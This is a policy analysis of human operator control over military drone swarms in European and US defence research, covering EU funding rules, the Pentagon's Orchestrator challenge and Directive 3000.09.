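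Researchers also lose much of their influence over how an algorithm is used once they publish it. A university can refuse to work with a partner who wants to add warheads, but it cannot withdraw an algorithm that anyone can download. An armed force that adopts the algorithm will decide what its operators see and when they can stop an attack, so most of the responsibility for human control then falls on the programme that builds the armed version.

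## Operator control in European defence research

Whoever pays for swarm research can decide early how much attention the operator gets. Four questions help to judge a programme:

- Does it fund research on operators, for example on how many drones they can follow and what they need to see?
- Does it test operators under realistic conditions, with as many drones, alerts and jammed links as they would face in a war?
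- Does it require a way to stop the swarm?
- Does it publish the results?

A programme can do well on one question and badly on another. For example, engineers might spend two years on a new display, then test it on a calm day with four drones and the display's designer at the controls. A requirement to stop the swarm is of little use unless it specifies how quickly the drones must stop and what happens to those that don't receive the order. Without published results, outsiders can't tell whether a programme neglects operators or studies them in secret. But armed forces have good reasons to withhold some results, since a report on how operators cope with jamming would help an enemy choose a jammer.

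### European swarm research in 2019

The European Union began to fund defence research directly in 2015. It also funded civil research with possible security uses, while the European Defence Agency (EDA), an EU body, coordinated joint projects between member states. Verbruggen surveyed swarm research under all these arrangements. Verbruggen's project list, *Supplementary documentation to European Union Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Paper no. 65* (2019), has 17 entries for EU projects and calls and 15 for work that European countries or companies funded themselves.

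Swarms were a priority. EuroSWARM was one of only three projects in the EU's first pilot scheme for defence research. OCEAN2020 received €35 million of the €90 million budget of the next scheme, the Preparatory Action on Defence Research. Verbruggen discussed these two projects and two others in more detail:

| Project | What it worked on | What Verbruggen found about the operator |
|---|---|---|
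| ASIMUT (2015–17) | Surveillance by a swarm of drones | A main aim was to reduce the operator's workload by having the drones make better use of their data |
| EuroSWARM (2016–17) | Mobile and fixed sensors that watch, for example, a hostile military camp | Its papers dealt mostly with detecting unusual behaviour, communication and dividing tasks |
| ROBORDER (2017–21) | Border surveillance with several types of vehicle | Most papers dealt with communications; one tried augmented and virtual reality for controlling the swarm |
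| OCEAN2020 (2018–21) | Linking uncrewed aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles to naval command centres | Its page on ethics covered privacy and human rights in the research itself, not the later use of the systems |

ASIMUT is the only entry in the EU list whose description mentions the operator's workload. OCEAN2020 took ethics seriously, but its ethics page hardly helps an operator, because a privacy rule for sea trials does not settle who can call back a swarm that is approaching a foreign warship.

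Verbruggen concluded that human control was a concern in some programmes and projects, but that not all of them seemed to have "structurally integrated" it as an essential part of swarm research. The evidence was limited to what researchers and companies had made public, and Verbruggen warned that secrecy made the lists neither representative nor exhaustive. Papers on algorithms may also be easier to publish than a company's work on its own control screen.

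Verbruggen urged the European Commission to make human control a central part of its defence research. Applicants already had to assess the ethical and legal aspects of their own projects. The European Defence Agency's guide to these assessments, published in March 2019, had a section on autonomy but did not mention the legal reviews that states must conduct for new weapons. Verbruggen also worried that the interests of industry might come before humanitarian ones, because the Commission's new defence department came under the commissioner for the internal market, not under the diplomats who negotiate on autonomous weapons.

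### The proposal to attack air defences

One group of applicants wanted to simulate armed swarms, though none of the EU projects in 2019 concerned them. Defense News' *Europeans propose siccing self-learning drone swarms on air defenses* (2019) described the plan, called SEAD Swarm (SEAD stands for "suppression of enemy air defences"). The drones would examine an air defence system, share their findings and plan an attack on its weak points. They might blind its radar, overwhelm its guns by diving at them in large numbers, or carry explosives or jammers.

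The Finnish company Insta led the consortium, which had 12 members from six countries and asked for about $2 million. In the first phase, attacking and defending software would fight each other in a simulator, and both sides would improve. The consortium did not plan to build any drones in that phase.

The members disagreed about how much weight to give to law and ethics. Christian Brandlhuber, an adviser at one of the companies, spoke of "heated discussions". A difficult case was a swarm that loses contact in the last phase of its attack, when a person is still supposed to pull the trigger. Verbruggen found Brandlhuber's statements vague and non-committal. But Brandlhuber also sensibly proposed that the partners settle the rules of engagement first, then the technical requirements, and only then consider buying anything.

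A swarm trained in a simulator can also learn tactics that leave its operator no time to decide. Suppose a person needs 20 seconds to approve an attack, but the simulated swarm never has to wait for approval. The software may then learn to strike during the 10 seconds in which a launcher reloads. In a real attack, the operator would have to approve the strike without checking it or give up the tactic. If the simulator included the approval delay and lost communication links from the start, the software could search for tactics that leave time for a decision.

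It is unclear whether the EU ever funded SEAD Swarm. In December 2020, the partners in ARTUS, a small swarm of ground vehicles, signed a grant from the same call for "emerging game-changers", according to the European Defence Agency's *Autonomous Rough-terrain Transport UGV Swarm (ARTUS)*. That grant came under a subtopic on helping soldiers, so it does not show that SEAD Swarm lost to ARTUS.

Other projects have since taken up parts of the idea, though they may not derive from it. AI-WASP, led by the Finnish company Patria, is developing a single airborne device for secure communication, radio surveillance and electronic attack, for use on crewed and uncrewed aircraft. It covers the jamming envisaged in SEAD Swarm, but not the explosives. The European Commission (2025) awarded it up to €44.9 million towards a total cost of €52.4 million.

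European companies were already working on armed swarms with other funding. Verbruggen's list includes the Warmate, a loitering munition for "surgical swarm attacks" that Germany's Rheinmetall and Poland's WB Group fitted to a ground robot, and MBDA's Smart Glider, a gliding weapon that can also attack in swarms.

### What the European Defence Fund excludes

In 2021 the EU replaced its trial schemes with the European Defence Fund. *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* gives the Fund €9.45 billion until the end of 2027, a third of it for research and the rest for development.

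Article 10 of the European Defence Fund regulation bars the Fund from supporting anything that international law prohibits, or the development of lethal autonomous weapons that strike humans "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over the choice of targets and the decision to attack them. The Fund may still support early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes. In *The European Defence Fund*, Turek (2024), a European Parliament lawyer writing in a personal capacity, called the regulation the first legally binding international act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons.

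The exclusion clearly covers a swarm that hunts soldiers and offers no means for a person to intervene. Other swarms are harder to place, partly because the regulation does not define meaningful human control:

- A swarm has two modes, one in which the operator approves each strike and one in which it attacks by itself. Control is *possible*, so the project may qualify even if the manual recommends the automatic mode.
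- A swarm attacks radar stations with explosives. Its software aims at a machine, but soldiers may be working inside.
- A swarm only jams radars. It is not lethal, so the exclusion does not apply, although the jamming may clear the way for bombers.
- A swarm shoots down incoming drones. It can probably count as a defensive countermeasure.

The rule could become stricter. According to one of the regulation's recitals, which explain the reasons for it, eligibility should follow developments in international law (EU Monitor, *Considerations on COM(2018)476*). But states have not yet agreed on a treaty on autonomous weapons, and the Fund's present term ends in December 2027. A treaty after that date could affect only a successor to the Fund.

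The exclusion also applies only to what the Fund supports. Member states can develop other weapons with their own money and keep discretion over exports, even of products that contain the results of Fund research. The EDA's largest research and technology project, for example, develops highly autonomous ground combat vehicles. Shephard Media's *European Defence Agency ploughs millions into autonomy for combat UGVs* put its budget at €35.5 million, with nine member states and 28 industrial partners. The EDA has an action plan for its work on autonomous systems, which its *Shelter from the swarm* describes as a way to speed up development while upholding reliability and ethical standards. That commitment is general, whereas Article 10 gives officials a legal reason to refuse a grant.

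### How the ethics review works

Applicants first assess the ethics of their own project. Before signing a grant agreement, the Commission screens each proposal for serious ethical issues with the help of independent experts and, where appropriate, carries out a fuller assessment. It must reject any proposal it considers ethically unacceptable, and the grant agreement must set conditions for ethically sensitive work. Participants also need any approvals that national or local ethics committees require.

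ENAAT (2025), a European network that campaigns against the arms trade, criticised the reliance on applicants' own assessments and said they were basically "a box-ticking exercise". It added that the European Ombudsman and several members of the European Parliament had complained about a lack of transparency. ENAAT is not neutral, and its description leaves out that the experts can push for conditions or a rejection. But the experts do depend heavily on what applicants tell them.

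The review also comes too early to reveal most problems with operators, because the display usually doesn't exist yet when the experts read a proposal. A consortium could truthfully write that its camera swarm carries no weapons and that a person supervises it, and nobody would know that the person loses track when there are more than ten drones. The regulation calls for experts from a variety of backgrounds, above all in defence ethics, but does not specifically require anyone who has tested operators. To address this, the grant agreement could require the consortium to run an operator trial halfway through the project and change the design if the trial goes badly.

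Applicants have little financial reason to volunteer for such a trial. The regulation lists six criteria for choosing among proposals, including excellence, innovation, competitiveness and cross-border cooperation, but operator control is not one of them. A consortium that spends a tenth of its budget on operator trials therefore gains an advantage only if the evaluators count the trials as excellence or innovation.

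### What newer projects ask of the operator

Three members of the SEAD Swarm consortium, Insta, Diehl Defence and Milrem, later joined the consortium for iMUGS, a European project on ground robots (Fiorenza, 2020). At a demonstration in Lehnin, Germany, people gave orders to a computer, whose autonomy software then gave orders to the selected vehicles, according to EDR Magazine's *The IMUGS I project*. The swarm commanders at Fort Campbell used a similar program and had more work whenever they could not trust its choice of vehicles. An iMUGS operator would therefore need to see which vehicles the computer had chosen and be able to change the selection quickly.

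The European Defence Agency's *EDA-managed project develops demonstrator for intelligent swarm of robots* (2023) reports that ARTUS ended with a demonstration of a small swarm that can carry loads or observe for an infantry platoon. Even a few vehicles could overload a soldier who may also have to watch for the enemy. A realistic test would give the operator a second task, because someone sitting at a table with a tablet can give the vehicles their full attention.

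Operators have fewer chances to intervene with underwater swarms because radio waves hardly travel through seawater. The European Defence Agency (2026) reports that its SABUVIS II project on such swarms built simulation environments in which engineers could evaluate and validate the swarm's behaviour before deployment. Such testing is worth funding when nobody can supervise the vehicles continuously, but its usefulness depends on how well the simulated sea matches the real one.

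In ALTISS, a surveillance project, a single operator oversees the whole swarm. The Brussels Times' *EU-funded drone swarms promise faster threat detection* describes software that assigns tasks automatically and drones that detect events themselves, which should reduce the need for people to watch the pictures continuously. The drones can also detect a radio signal, estimate where it comes from and steer their cameras automatically. All this should save the operator a lot of work, but the operator could lose track of what the swarm is doing between alerts. To find out whether the saved work is worth that risk, the project would have to measure how quickly and accurately operators respond to alerts after a long quiet spell.

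SWARM-C3 comes closest to what Verbruggen recommended, because it focuses on how people command swarms. The Finnish research centre VTT coordinates the project and describes its purpose as the ethical use of robotic swarms in defensive military operations. The project aims to produce a concept for managing swarms on land, at sea and in the air, including decision support and the interface between people and machines. Insta is working on how operators and several swarms can plan and carry out tasks together.

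The Fund gave SWARM-C3 €4 million for three years, about an eleventh of the grant for AI-WASP. A concept costs less to develop than an airborne jammer, so the smaller grant doesn't prove that the Commission considers operators unimportant. Insta's *EU-funded project SWARM‑C3 launches* (2025) gives June 2025 as the start date, so the results may not be complete until 2028. By then, the designers of other projects may already have decided what their operators can see.

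### The 2026 swarm challenge

The Fund's plans for 2026 include a competition to find threats on the ground with swarms of small robots and drones. The European Commission's *2026 call topic descriptions* (2025) allocate €23 million of the €30 million budget to the competing teams, up to €4.6 million each, and €7 million to an organiser. The competition lasts four years, with field tests, some at night, at two or more sites each year. The teams must find threats such as mines, roadside bombs, enemy drones, hidden snipers and soldiers on foot. The swarm is meant to protect soldiers, but an artillery crew could also use its map to choose targets.

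Under this call, the systems must be easy for operators to manage. The Commission also wants an intuitive interface that alerts people, helps them make informed decisions and may suggest plans for them to approve.

But the preliminary test plan measures success only by how often a system misclassifies a threat. The organisers will apply this measure to recorded sensor data and to the maps that the swarms produce. Suppose two teams each misclassify 10 objects out of 100. One team's display marks eight of the ten errors as uncertain and shows the operator a picture of each, while the other team's display shows all 100 objects with the same confidence. Both teams have an error rate of 10 per cent, although the first operator can catch most of the mistakes and the second has no reason to doubt any of them. A team that wants to win will therefore improve its object-recognition software before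 its display.

The organisers could add a test in which soldiers have a few minutes to decide which of the reported threats are real. This would be harder to run fairly, because people differ in skill and improve with practice, so the organisers would need many participants to compare the teams. They could still include the test in the detailed plan they have to write for each year, since they must discuss the plan with the teams and consider whether the measures reflect military needs.

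The call gives less attention to lost links and to stopping the drones. The systems should be able to navigate with or without satellites, but jam-resistant communication between drones is optional, and the plan includes no test of what an operator does when contact fails. The call does not list a stop command among its requirements. All systems must follow the test sites' safety rules, which may well require one, but a switch that protects spectators on a test range may not work over ten kilometres with a jammer nearby.

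Another topic in the 2026 programme, the protection of cables and pipelines on the seabed, states more directly that the uncrewed systems should be able to work as a swarm while allowing the operator to take control efficiently "whenever needed". The Commission did not specify how quickly. Engineers often send underwater signals as sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres per second, so an order to a vehicle 15 kilometres away would take ten seconds to arrive, and the reply another ten. A precise requirement would state how much delay is acceptable and what the vehicle must do in the meantime.

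In a €24 million topic on electronic warfare at sea, the Commission expects AI to automate some responses to threats. It notes that this would require armed forces to re-evaluate human-machine control and their rules of engagement.

### German, Swedish and British projects

Germany's armed forces have funded research on software that learns its own tactics. A Bundeswehr research centre launched GhostPlay in 2021 to demonstrate that AI can teach itself the best tactical behaviour under uncertainty, according to *Are You REDy?*. The method resembles that of SEAD Swarm. An operator who knows a playbook can foresee what "encircle" will look like, but may not recognise a tactic that the software found by itself. However, GhostPlay could help operators by giving them a capable simulated enemy to train against. Such exercises could be much closer to the workload of a real battle than demonstrations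 without an enemy that fights back.

Verbruggen's list includes Saab's Piraya, a Swedish project to develop a swarm of uncrewed boats. Verbruggen could not establish its dates, and the entry contains no information about its operators. Sweden is also one of six countries that signed a letter of intent to join the development of AI-WASP and promised national funding.

Janes reported that in Britain's public swarm demonstration of April 2026, commanders directed the mission from a shipping container about 80 kilometres behind an imaginary front line and from a vehicle much closer to it. This was more realistic than controlling the drones from the edge of the field. But each drone also had its own human pilot, a safety requirement that would not apply in a real operation. The pilots were a sensible precaution, but because they were ready to intervene, the trial could not establish whether one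 operator can stop a swarm that goes wrong.

British, American and Australian soldiers tested swarm tactics on Salisbury Plain in 2026. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) wrote that the drones autonomously picked out targets in woodland. An Australian drone operator, Lance Corporal Kai Smith, described the software as "pretty simple" and said the drones flew to a location and divided up the sector. The soldiers had programmed the swarms themselves, which could bring a playbook closer to what its users need. But a soldier who changes a tactic the night before a mission has little time to test how the whole swarm will behave.

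RUSI thinks a focus on fully autonomous swarms overlooks gains that are available sooner. It considers some automatic responses to electronic warfare, such as changing route or returning, technically feasible for a salvo of drones under one operator. Both would be simple enough to explain to an operator and to test on each drone separately. A British programme that started with them would have a way to handle lost links before it attempted anything more ambitious.

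### What has changed since 2019

European research now addresses the operator's role more explicitly than it did when Verbruggen surveyed it. A binding rule on human control applies to a fund about a hundred times the size of the Preparatory Action, one project deals mainly with commanding swarms, and the latest calls include requirements for the operator's interface and for taking over control. But human control is still not as central to the programme as Verbruggen asked, and a team can win the 2026 competition without showing that its operator made good decisions.

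It is much harder to tell whether anyone tests operators under heavy load and jamming, because the Fund's rules keep many results from the public. Any research project may have to write a "special report" on its aims, results and tests. National authorities can read these reports only after the Commission has ensured that they will keep them confidential. A demanding operator trial could therefore have taken place without any outsider hearing of it.

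The 2026 competition will be somewhat more open. Teams can generally publish their own results. The organisers will also write summaries, which they can publish once the teams have had a chance to comment and the granting authority has approved them. The participating teams will receive the sensor data and can use it to improve their software.

The lack of publications is therefore weak evidence that European researchers neglect operators. The lack of requirements in the Commission's calls is stronger evidence, because the calls are public. The plan for the 2026 competition is not secret, and it includes no measure of operator performance. Teams may still run operator trials, but they are not required to.

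A survey like Verbruggen's would also take more work today. The EU list of 2019 had 17 entries from more than a decade, while the Commission selected 57 defence projects of all kinds in the 2025 round alone, according to VTT's *Finnish companies strengthening Europe's defence* (2026). The European Parliament is poorly placed to check them because, as Verbruggen noted, it had given up scrutiny of the Fund's spending apart from annual reports and a full evaluation in 2027. For that evaluation, the Commission could ask every swarm project how many drones each operator supervised, how many errors the operator missed and how long a stop order took to reach the last drone. It could publish the totals without revealing sensitive technical details such as radio frequencies.

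## Operator control in US defence research

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) took over the Pentagon's main drone initiative in late 2025. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* puts its 2027 budget request at roughly $54 billion, several times the European Defence Fund's seven-year budget. The Pentagon has also had a written policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012, but its most open research on swarm operators comes from a programme that ended in 2021.

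### From Perdix to Replicator

In October 2016, three Navy fighters released 103 small Perdix drones over a test range at China Lake, California. The swarm rearranged itself after a few drones seemed to crash. The Pentagon promised in its announcement that people would always be in the loop in its future battle networks. The demonstration did little to support that promise, because the drones were unarmed and the published results covered their behaviour in the air, not what an operator could follow or stop.

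The Navy's trials from the same period had a similar weakness. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* reports that the Navy's SWARM event used about a dozen autonomous boats in very simple manoeuvres, and that its LOCUST drones flew choreographed manoeuvres. An operator has almost nothing to decide during a choreographed flight, so a successful flight is poor evidence of operator control.

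OFFSET, short for "OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics", gave the operator a larger role. DARPA started the programme in 2017 to let small infantry units use swarms of 250 or more air and ground vehicles in cities. It divided the work into five areas: tactics, autonomy, the human-swarm team, a virtual environment and a physical test bed. Only the human-swarm team area dealt mainly with people, but a library of ready-made tactics also shortens the orders a commander has to give, and the virtual environment lets the commander rehearse them.

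OFFSET also produced public results, including the study of the commanders' workload at Fort Campbell. In that exercise, the enemy's devices could disable individual vehicles, but the worst network failure was an accident. The exercise therefore provides more evidence about how a commander copes with a network failure than about what happens when an opponent causes one at the worst moment.

Replicator, which Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced in August 2023, had a different purpose. Its public goal was to deliver thousands of small autonomous drones within two years, though it also paid for software to coordinate them. Defense One reports that it missed the deadline.

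A goal of that kind can determine how operators are used without anyone explicitly deciding it. A force with 3,000 drones has to train 3,000 pilots if each drone needs its own, but only 300 operators if each can supervise ten. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, foresaw both the pressure towards autonomy and immense difficulties with technology and personnel. Hicks had approved the current policy on autonomous weapons only seven months before launching Replicator. Buying so many drones made it more tempting to use the freedom that policy allows.

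DAWG continued Replicator's work under US Special Operations Command. Its initial budget was $225 million, according to CSIS, so the request for 2027 is about 240 times as large. Replicator had not solved the problem of how a commander without hundreds of spare pilots could use all these drones, and DAWG's first prominent project returned to it.

### The Orchestrator challenge

On 13 January 2026, DAWG, the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit offered companies up to $100 million to build an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that turns a commander's intent into instructions for a mixed group of air, ground and sea vehicles. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) calls for commanders to be able to give orders by voice, text or touch. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then DAWG's director, wanted them to use plain language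 instead of "clicking through menus or programming behaviors".

Companies had twelve days to apply. Breaking Defense reported that those selected had to be ready to start testing within ten days of being notified. A company that fails one round, or "sprint", cannot enter the next. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes five phases over six months, from software development to real-world tests. The later phases include finding targets and eventually attacking them.

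Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that the companies would work side by side with operators and prove their software in an operational environment. Testing software with operators is much better than having its designer demonstrate it, but the pace makes some tests difficult. A company can prepare a demonstration in ten days, but it takes longer to find soldiers who have never used the product, train them and see how they perform after several dull hours.

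Breaking Defense quotes two sample orders from the guidance for companies. One, "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", specifies the vehicles and the formation, so the operator can see at once whether the software has interpreted it correctly. The other tells the vehicles to hold position, save their batteries and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". It doesn't specify what counts as a threat or how the vehicles should respond. They might report, follow or attack a boat that crosses the line, even if it is a fishing boat.

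A sergeant who received the same order would know the unit's rules and could ask about anything they didn't cover. If software fills the gap by itself, the operator may never notice that it made a decision. The display could prevent this by showing the software's interpretation before the vehicles move, for example "report armed boats that cross Line Bravo; do not fire". This check matters more for spoken orders, because the voice system that Ameri and colleagues tested wrongly executed some critical commands even with clean audio.

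According to Breaking Defense, another difficulty is getting the software to adapt its plan without freezing up and asking the human for new instructions. Fewer questions mean less work for the operator, who cannot answer them anyway when jamming has cut the link. But the operator exercises control partly by answering such questions. An Orchestrator could sensibly change a route without asking, but the operator should decide whether to replace a destroyed target with a new one.

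Donovan called the human the "ethical decision maker", who must always understand what the system is doing and why. Donovan also wanted to attack at greater speed and tempo to overwhelm adversaries. These aims conflict once the software has saved all the time it can on routes and formations, because the only time left to save is the time an operator spends looking at targets.

The most useful requirement for human control is that displays must prevent "false assumptions of control" when links fail. Without a pass mark, it would have little effect, because a company could satisfy it with an icon that turns from green to grey. Testers could cut the links to 12 of 40 vehicles without telling the operator, wait half a minute, and ask which vehicles would still obey an order to stop. An operator who identifies only ten of the 12 lost links falsely assumes control of two armed vehicles. Testers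 could repeat this with delayed signals, which are harder to notice than lost ones.

The software must also work with intermittent links and may eventually have to run without a cloud connection. The public announcement does not require a stop command, though the longer guidance to companies could.

The department reported on the challenge on 19 November 2026, ten months after the launch of what was meant to be a six-month competition. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the department said the evaluation had focused on software that lets operators "task, manage and understand" different vehicles. Senior Chief Petty Officer Max Strasiser, who manages the Pentagon's uncrewed systems, said the work would cut operators' workload, make them more responsive and give commanders more options. The department named no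 winners and promised to publish the results when the challenge is complete.

Workload and responsiveness are worth measuring, but a system can improve both by having operators check less. Suppose an operator using one system takes ten minutes to review 20 proposed targets and rejects the four that are wrong, while an operator using another approves the whole list in one minute. The second system is faster and probably reduces workload, but it leads to four mistaken attacks. Understanding is a better measure, depending on how the testers define it. Nothing in the department's public descriptions shows that testers count the wrong targets an operator rejects, a count that would measure judgement over the use of force.

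### The limits that AI companies set

Several AI companies have joined the challenge on different terms. OpenAI takes part through Applied Intuition, which makes software for autonomous vehicles. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI limits its contribution to functions such as voice control and that its work does not include operating the swarm, integrating weapons or selecting targets. Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and xAI, which announced their merger in February 2026, are working on the entire project. Musk signed an open letter against autonomous weapons in 2015.

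Some defence officials favoured a limit similar to OpenAI's. They were worried about putting generative AI into weapons, and told Bloomberg that it should translate commands but not control how the drones behave.

This limit is sensible, but translation and targeting overlap. If an officer says "hit the trucks by the bridge", the software has to work out which bridge the officer means, how close "by" is and whether to include a parked bus. Suppose it tells the swarm to attack trucks within 200 metres of the northern bridge. Another program will choose the individual trucks, but the translation has already determined who is in danger. The officer keeps control of that decision only if the software shows the bridge and the 200-metre circle on a map and waits for confirmation.

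Anthropic asked the Pentagon to guarantee that it would not use Anthropic's AI for domestic surveillance, or to control autonomous weapons without adequate human oversight. The Pentagon refused and insisted that it could use commercial AI in any way American law permits.

The White House later gave agencies more power in such disputes. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs them to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policy, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). That wording could cover a company that insists on its own limits. Waivers can last at most a year. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) lists this among the main points for the law firm's clients.

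Suppliers' limits are a weak safeguard because the buyer can get the missing part elsewhere. OpenAI refuses to provide software that selects targets, but the Pentagon can get that software from another supplier, so rules that bind the Pentagon itself are more important.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The publicly available version dates from January 2023. The directive is meant to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements, and to limit their consequences, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*.

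The central rule of the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, “Autonomy in Weapon Systems”* (2023) requires designers to leave people "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not define "appropriate". American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level depends on the circumstances. Just Security lists some of these: the weapon's function, the time available, the surroundings and how the weapon might fail.

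This rule does not require a human in the loop. The directive sets out how officials may approve autonomous weapons, which would be pointless if a person had to approve every attack. A commander can exercise judgement before launch by deciding where the weapon goes, how long it operates and what it may attack, and with a swarm, one such decision may cover forty attacks.

Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the armed forces use them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three at both stages. The third is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before use.

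At the first review, the officials check that the design leaves room for human judgement and takes account of the risk to people and objects that are not targets. They also require a testing plan and a preliminary legal review. At the second review, they require evidence that the controls, tactics and training work. They also check that someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures, and that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon that behaves in unintended ways.

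The directive never uses the word "swarm", but its testing rules suit swarms fairly well. Testers must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", try the weapon against adversaries who adapt, and check after software changes that the safety features still work. The directive lists jamming, decoys and faulty interaction between people and machines among the causes of failure, so a swarm that flies perfectly but misleads its operator can count as a failure.

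Operators must also receive clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. The Pentagon's AI principles, which the directive incorporates, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Neither the directive nor the principles set a maximum time for a stop order to take effect or address what happens if the order reaches only part of the swarm.

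### Applying the directive to a swarm

The directive can require senior review for one swarm and not for another of the same size, depending on how their operators choose targets. A *semi-autonomous* weapon, which engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, needs no such review. A target group can be a particular formation of tanks but not a type of tank. The directive also exempts several defensive and non-lethal uses from review.

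| Swarm | Likely status | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| The operator picks three tanks and the drones divide them | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The operator picks a particular column of tanks and the drones choose among them | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The operator approves attacks on any tank in an area | Autonomous | Yes |
| The operator can switch between picking tanks and letting the drones hunt | Autonomous, because one mode is | Yes |
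| The drones shoot down drones attacking a staffed base, and a supervisor can stop them | Autonomous, but exempt as local defence | No |
| The drones only jam radars | Exempt as non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | No |
| The drones carry only cameras and send positions to artillery | Outside the directive as unarmed platforms | No |

Based on Auterion's account, the Swarm Forge test in Florida belongs in the first row, but it belongs in the third row if the leader drone chose the tanks itself.

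An armed swarm in the first row is exempt from senior review but still needs realistic testing, trained operators and an understandable display. The exemption means that senior officials outside the programme do not have to examine the swarm. This is a large gap for a swarm that attacks a column, because forty drones can choose among dozens of vehicles while the operator makes one selection. Whether the review takes place does not depend on the number of drones or the harm they could do.

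Another exemption could cover more than its drafters intended. It lets operator-supervised weapons select and engage equipment to defend deployed drones without a senior review. Suppose ten armed drones escort thirty others deep into enemy territory and attack any gun or radar that threatens them. The escorts are protecting drones, but the other side may see an offensive swarm clearing its own path. Although the exemption covers only equipment, attacking a gun would usually endanger its crew. A revised directive could close this gap by limiting the exemption to a fixed distance from the drones being protected.

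The last row of the table matters for unarmed swarms that might later carry the Pentagon's common munitions. While they carry only cameras, the directive's rules on displays and deactivation do not apply to them. Once a unit adds warheads, the designers must meet those rules with a display built for another purpose. If the armed version can find and attack targets by itself, it also needs senior approval.

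Officials must review an approved swarm again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. New tactics could change how a swarm behaves as a group without changing how any single drone flies. The developer is the first to judge whether such a change is substantial enough to require a new review.

In urgent cases, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review. A provision drafted in the U.S. Congress would require the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reasons for it, its expected duration and a description of the weapon. This would help lawmakers notice if waivers became routine, but a swarm could complete many missions in those 30 days.

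### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that it reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that.

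Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected a week later in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse how the changes might endanger American troops, allies and civilians. He asked what would prevent friendly fire, how the Pentagon would protect civilians in host countries, and whether DAWG had anyone working on civilian harm. He wanted answers within two weeks.

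The letter also makes the less familiar argument that an adversary could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing allied troops or civilians so that the host country would restrict American bases or flights. Swarms are particularly exposed to this because their drones share software. The adversary would gain more from the political damage than from the few drones it diverted.

CSIS, by contrast, argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia learns from every engagement in which it uses autonomous weapons. It adds that uncrewed systems keep people out of danger. A lost drone also requires no rescue, whereas the search for the two crew members of an American F-15E that Iranian forces shot down in April 2026 involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel.

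These are good reasons to start experiments soon. CSIS wants them held in the armed forces' own training and exercises, with systematic evaluation of how the software fails. This fits much of what Gallego wants. The conflict is over weapons that reach combat before anyone has completed such an evaluation. Delay has drawbacks, but experience from a rushed deployment is useful only if someone records the mistakes and corrects them.

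It is also unclear how much time a looser directive would save. The Pentagon has published little about its senior reviews, so outsiders cannot compare the delay from these reviews with delays from contracts or production. Hegseth has blamed the acquisition system for failing to keep pace with technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). If slow purchasing causes most of the delay, weakening the reviews will not produce many more drones.

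CSIS proposes extending the directive by defining an autonomous weapon as any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that commands other weapons. This matters for the Orchestrator because each drone under its command might attack only the target it receives and so look semi-autonomous, even though software selected the target. Reviewers who examined the drones one at a time would miss that selection.

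The proposed definition is useful where software selects targets. CSIS goes too far when it adds that the directive should cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. A program that schedules ammunition deliveries can contribute to a death, but senior officials would learn little about control over force by reviewing it. Limiting the extension to software that selects targets or orders attacks would keep the review manageable.

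The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also gives early September as the deadline. No revised text appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a revision without releasing it. Outsiders cannot tell whether it has kept the phrase about human judgment, changed the senior review or added exemptions, so the 2023 version remains the best available guide. Annual reviews will also make the rules less stable. A swarm that takes three years to develop could fall under three versions of the policy, so its designers would be wise to build in more operator control than the current version requires.

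On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Systems would have to let operators supervise and intervene, give them adequate monitoring data, and keep records of how the software selected targets. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

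The draft is more specific than the phrase "appropriate levels", and a record of near misses could reveal a shared fault before it killed anyone. However, the draft would require fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, which suits swarms badly because an operator cannot suddenly fly a hundred drones by hand. A command that makes every drone break off its attack and move to a safe area would be a better fail-safe for a large swarm, and lawmakers could allow either this or manual control.

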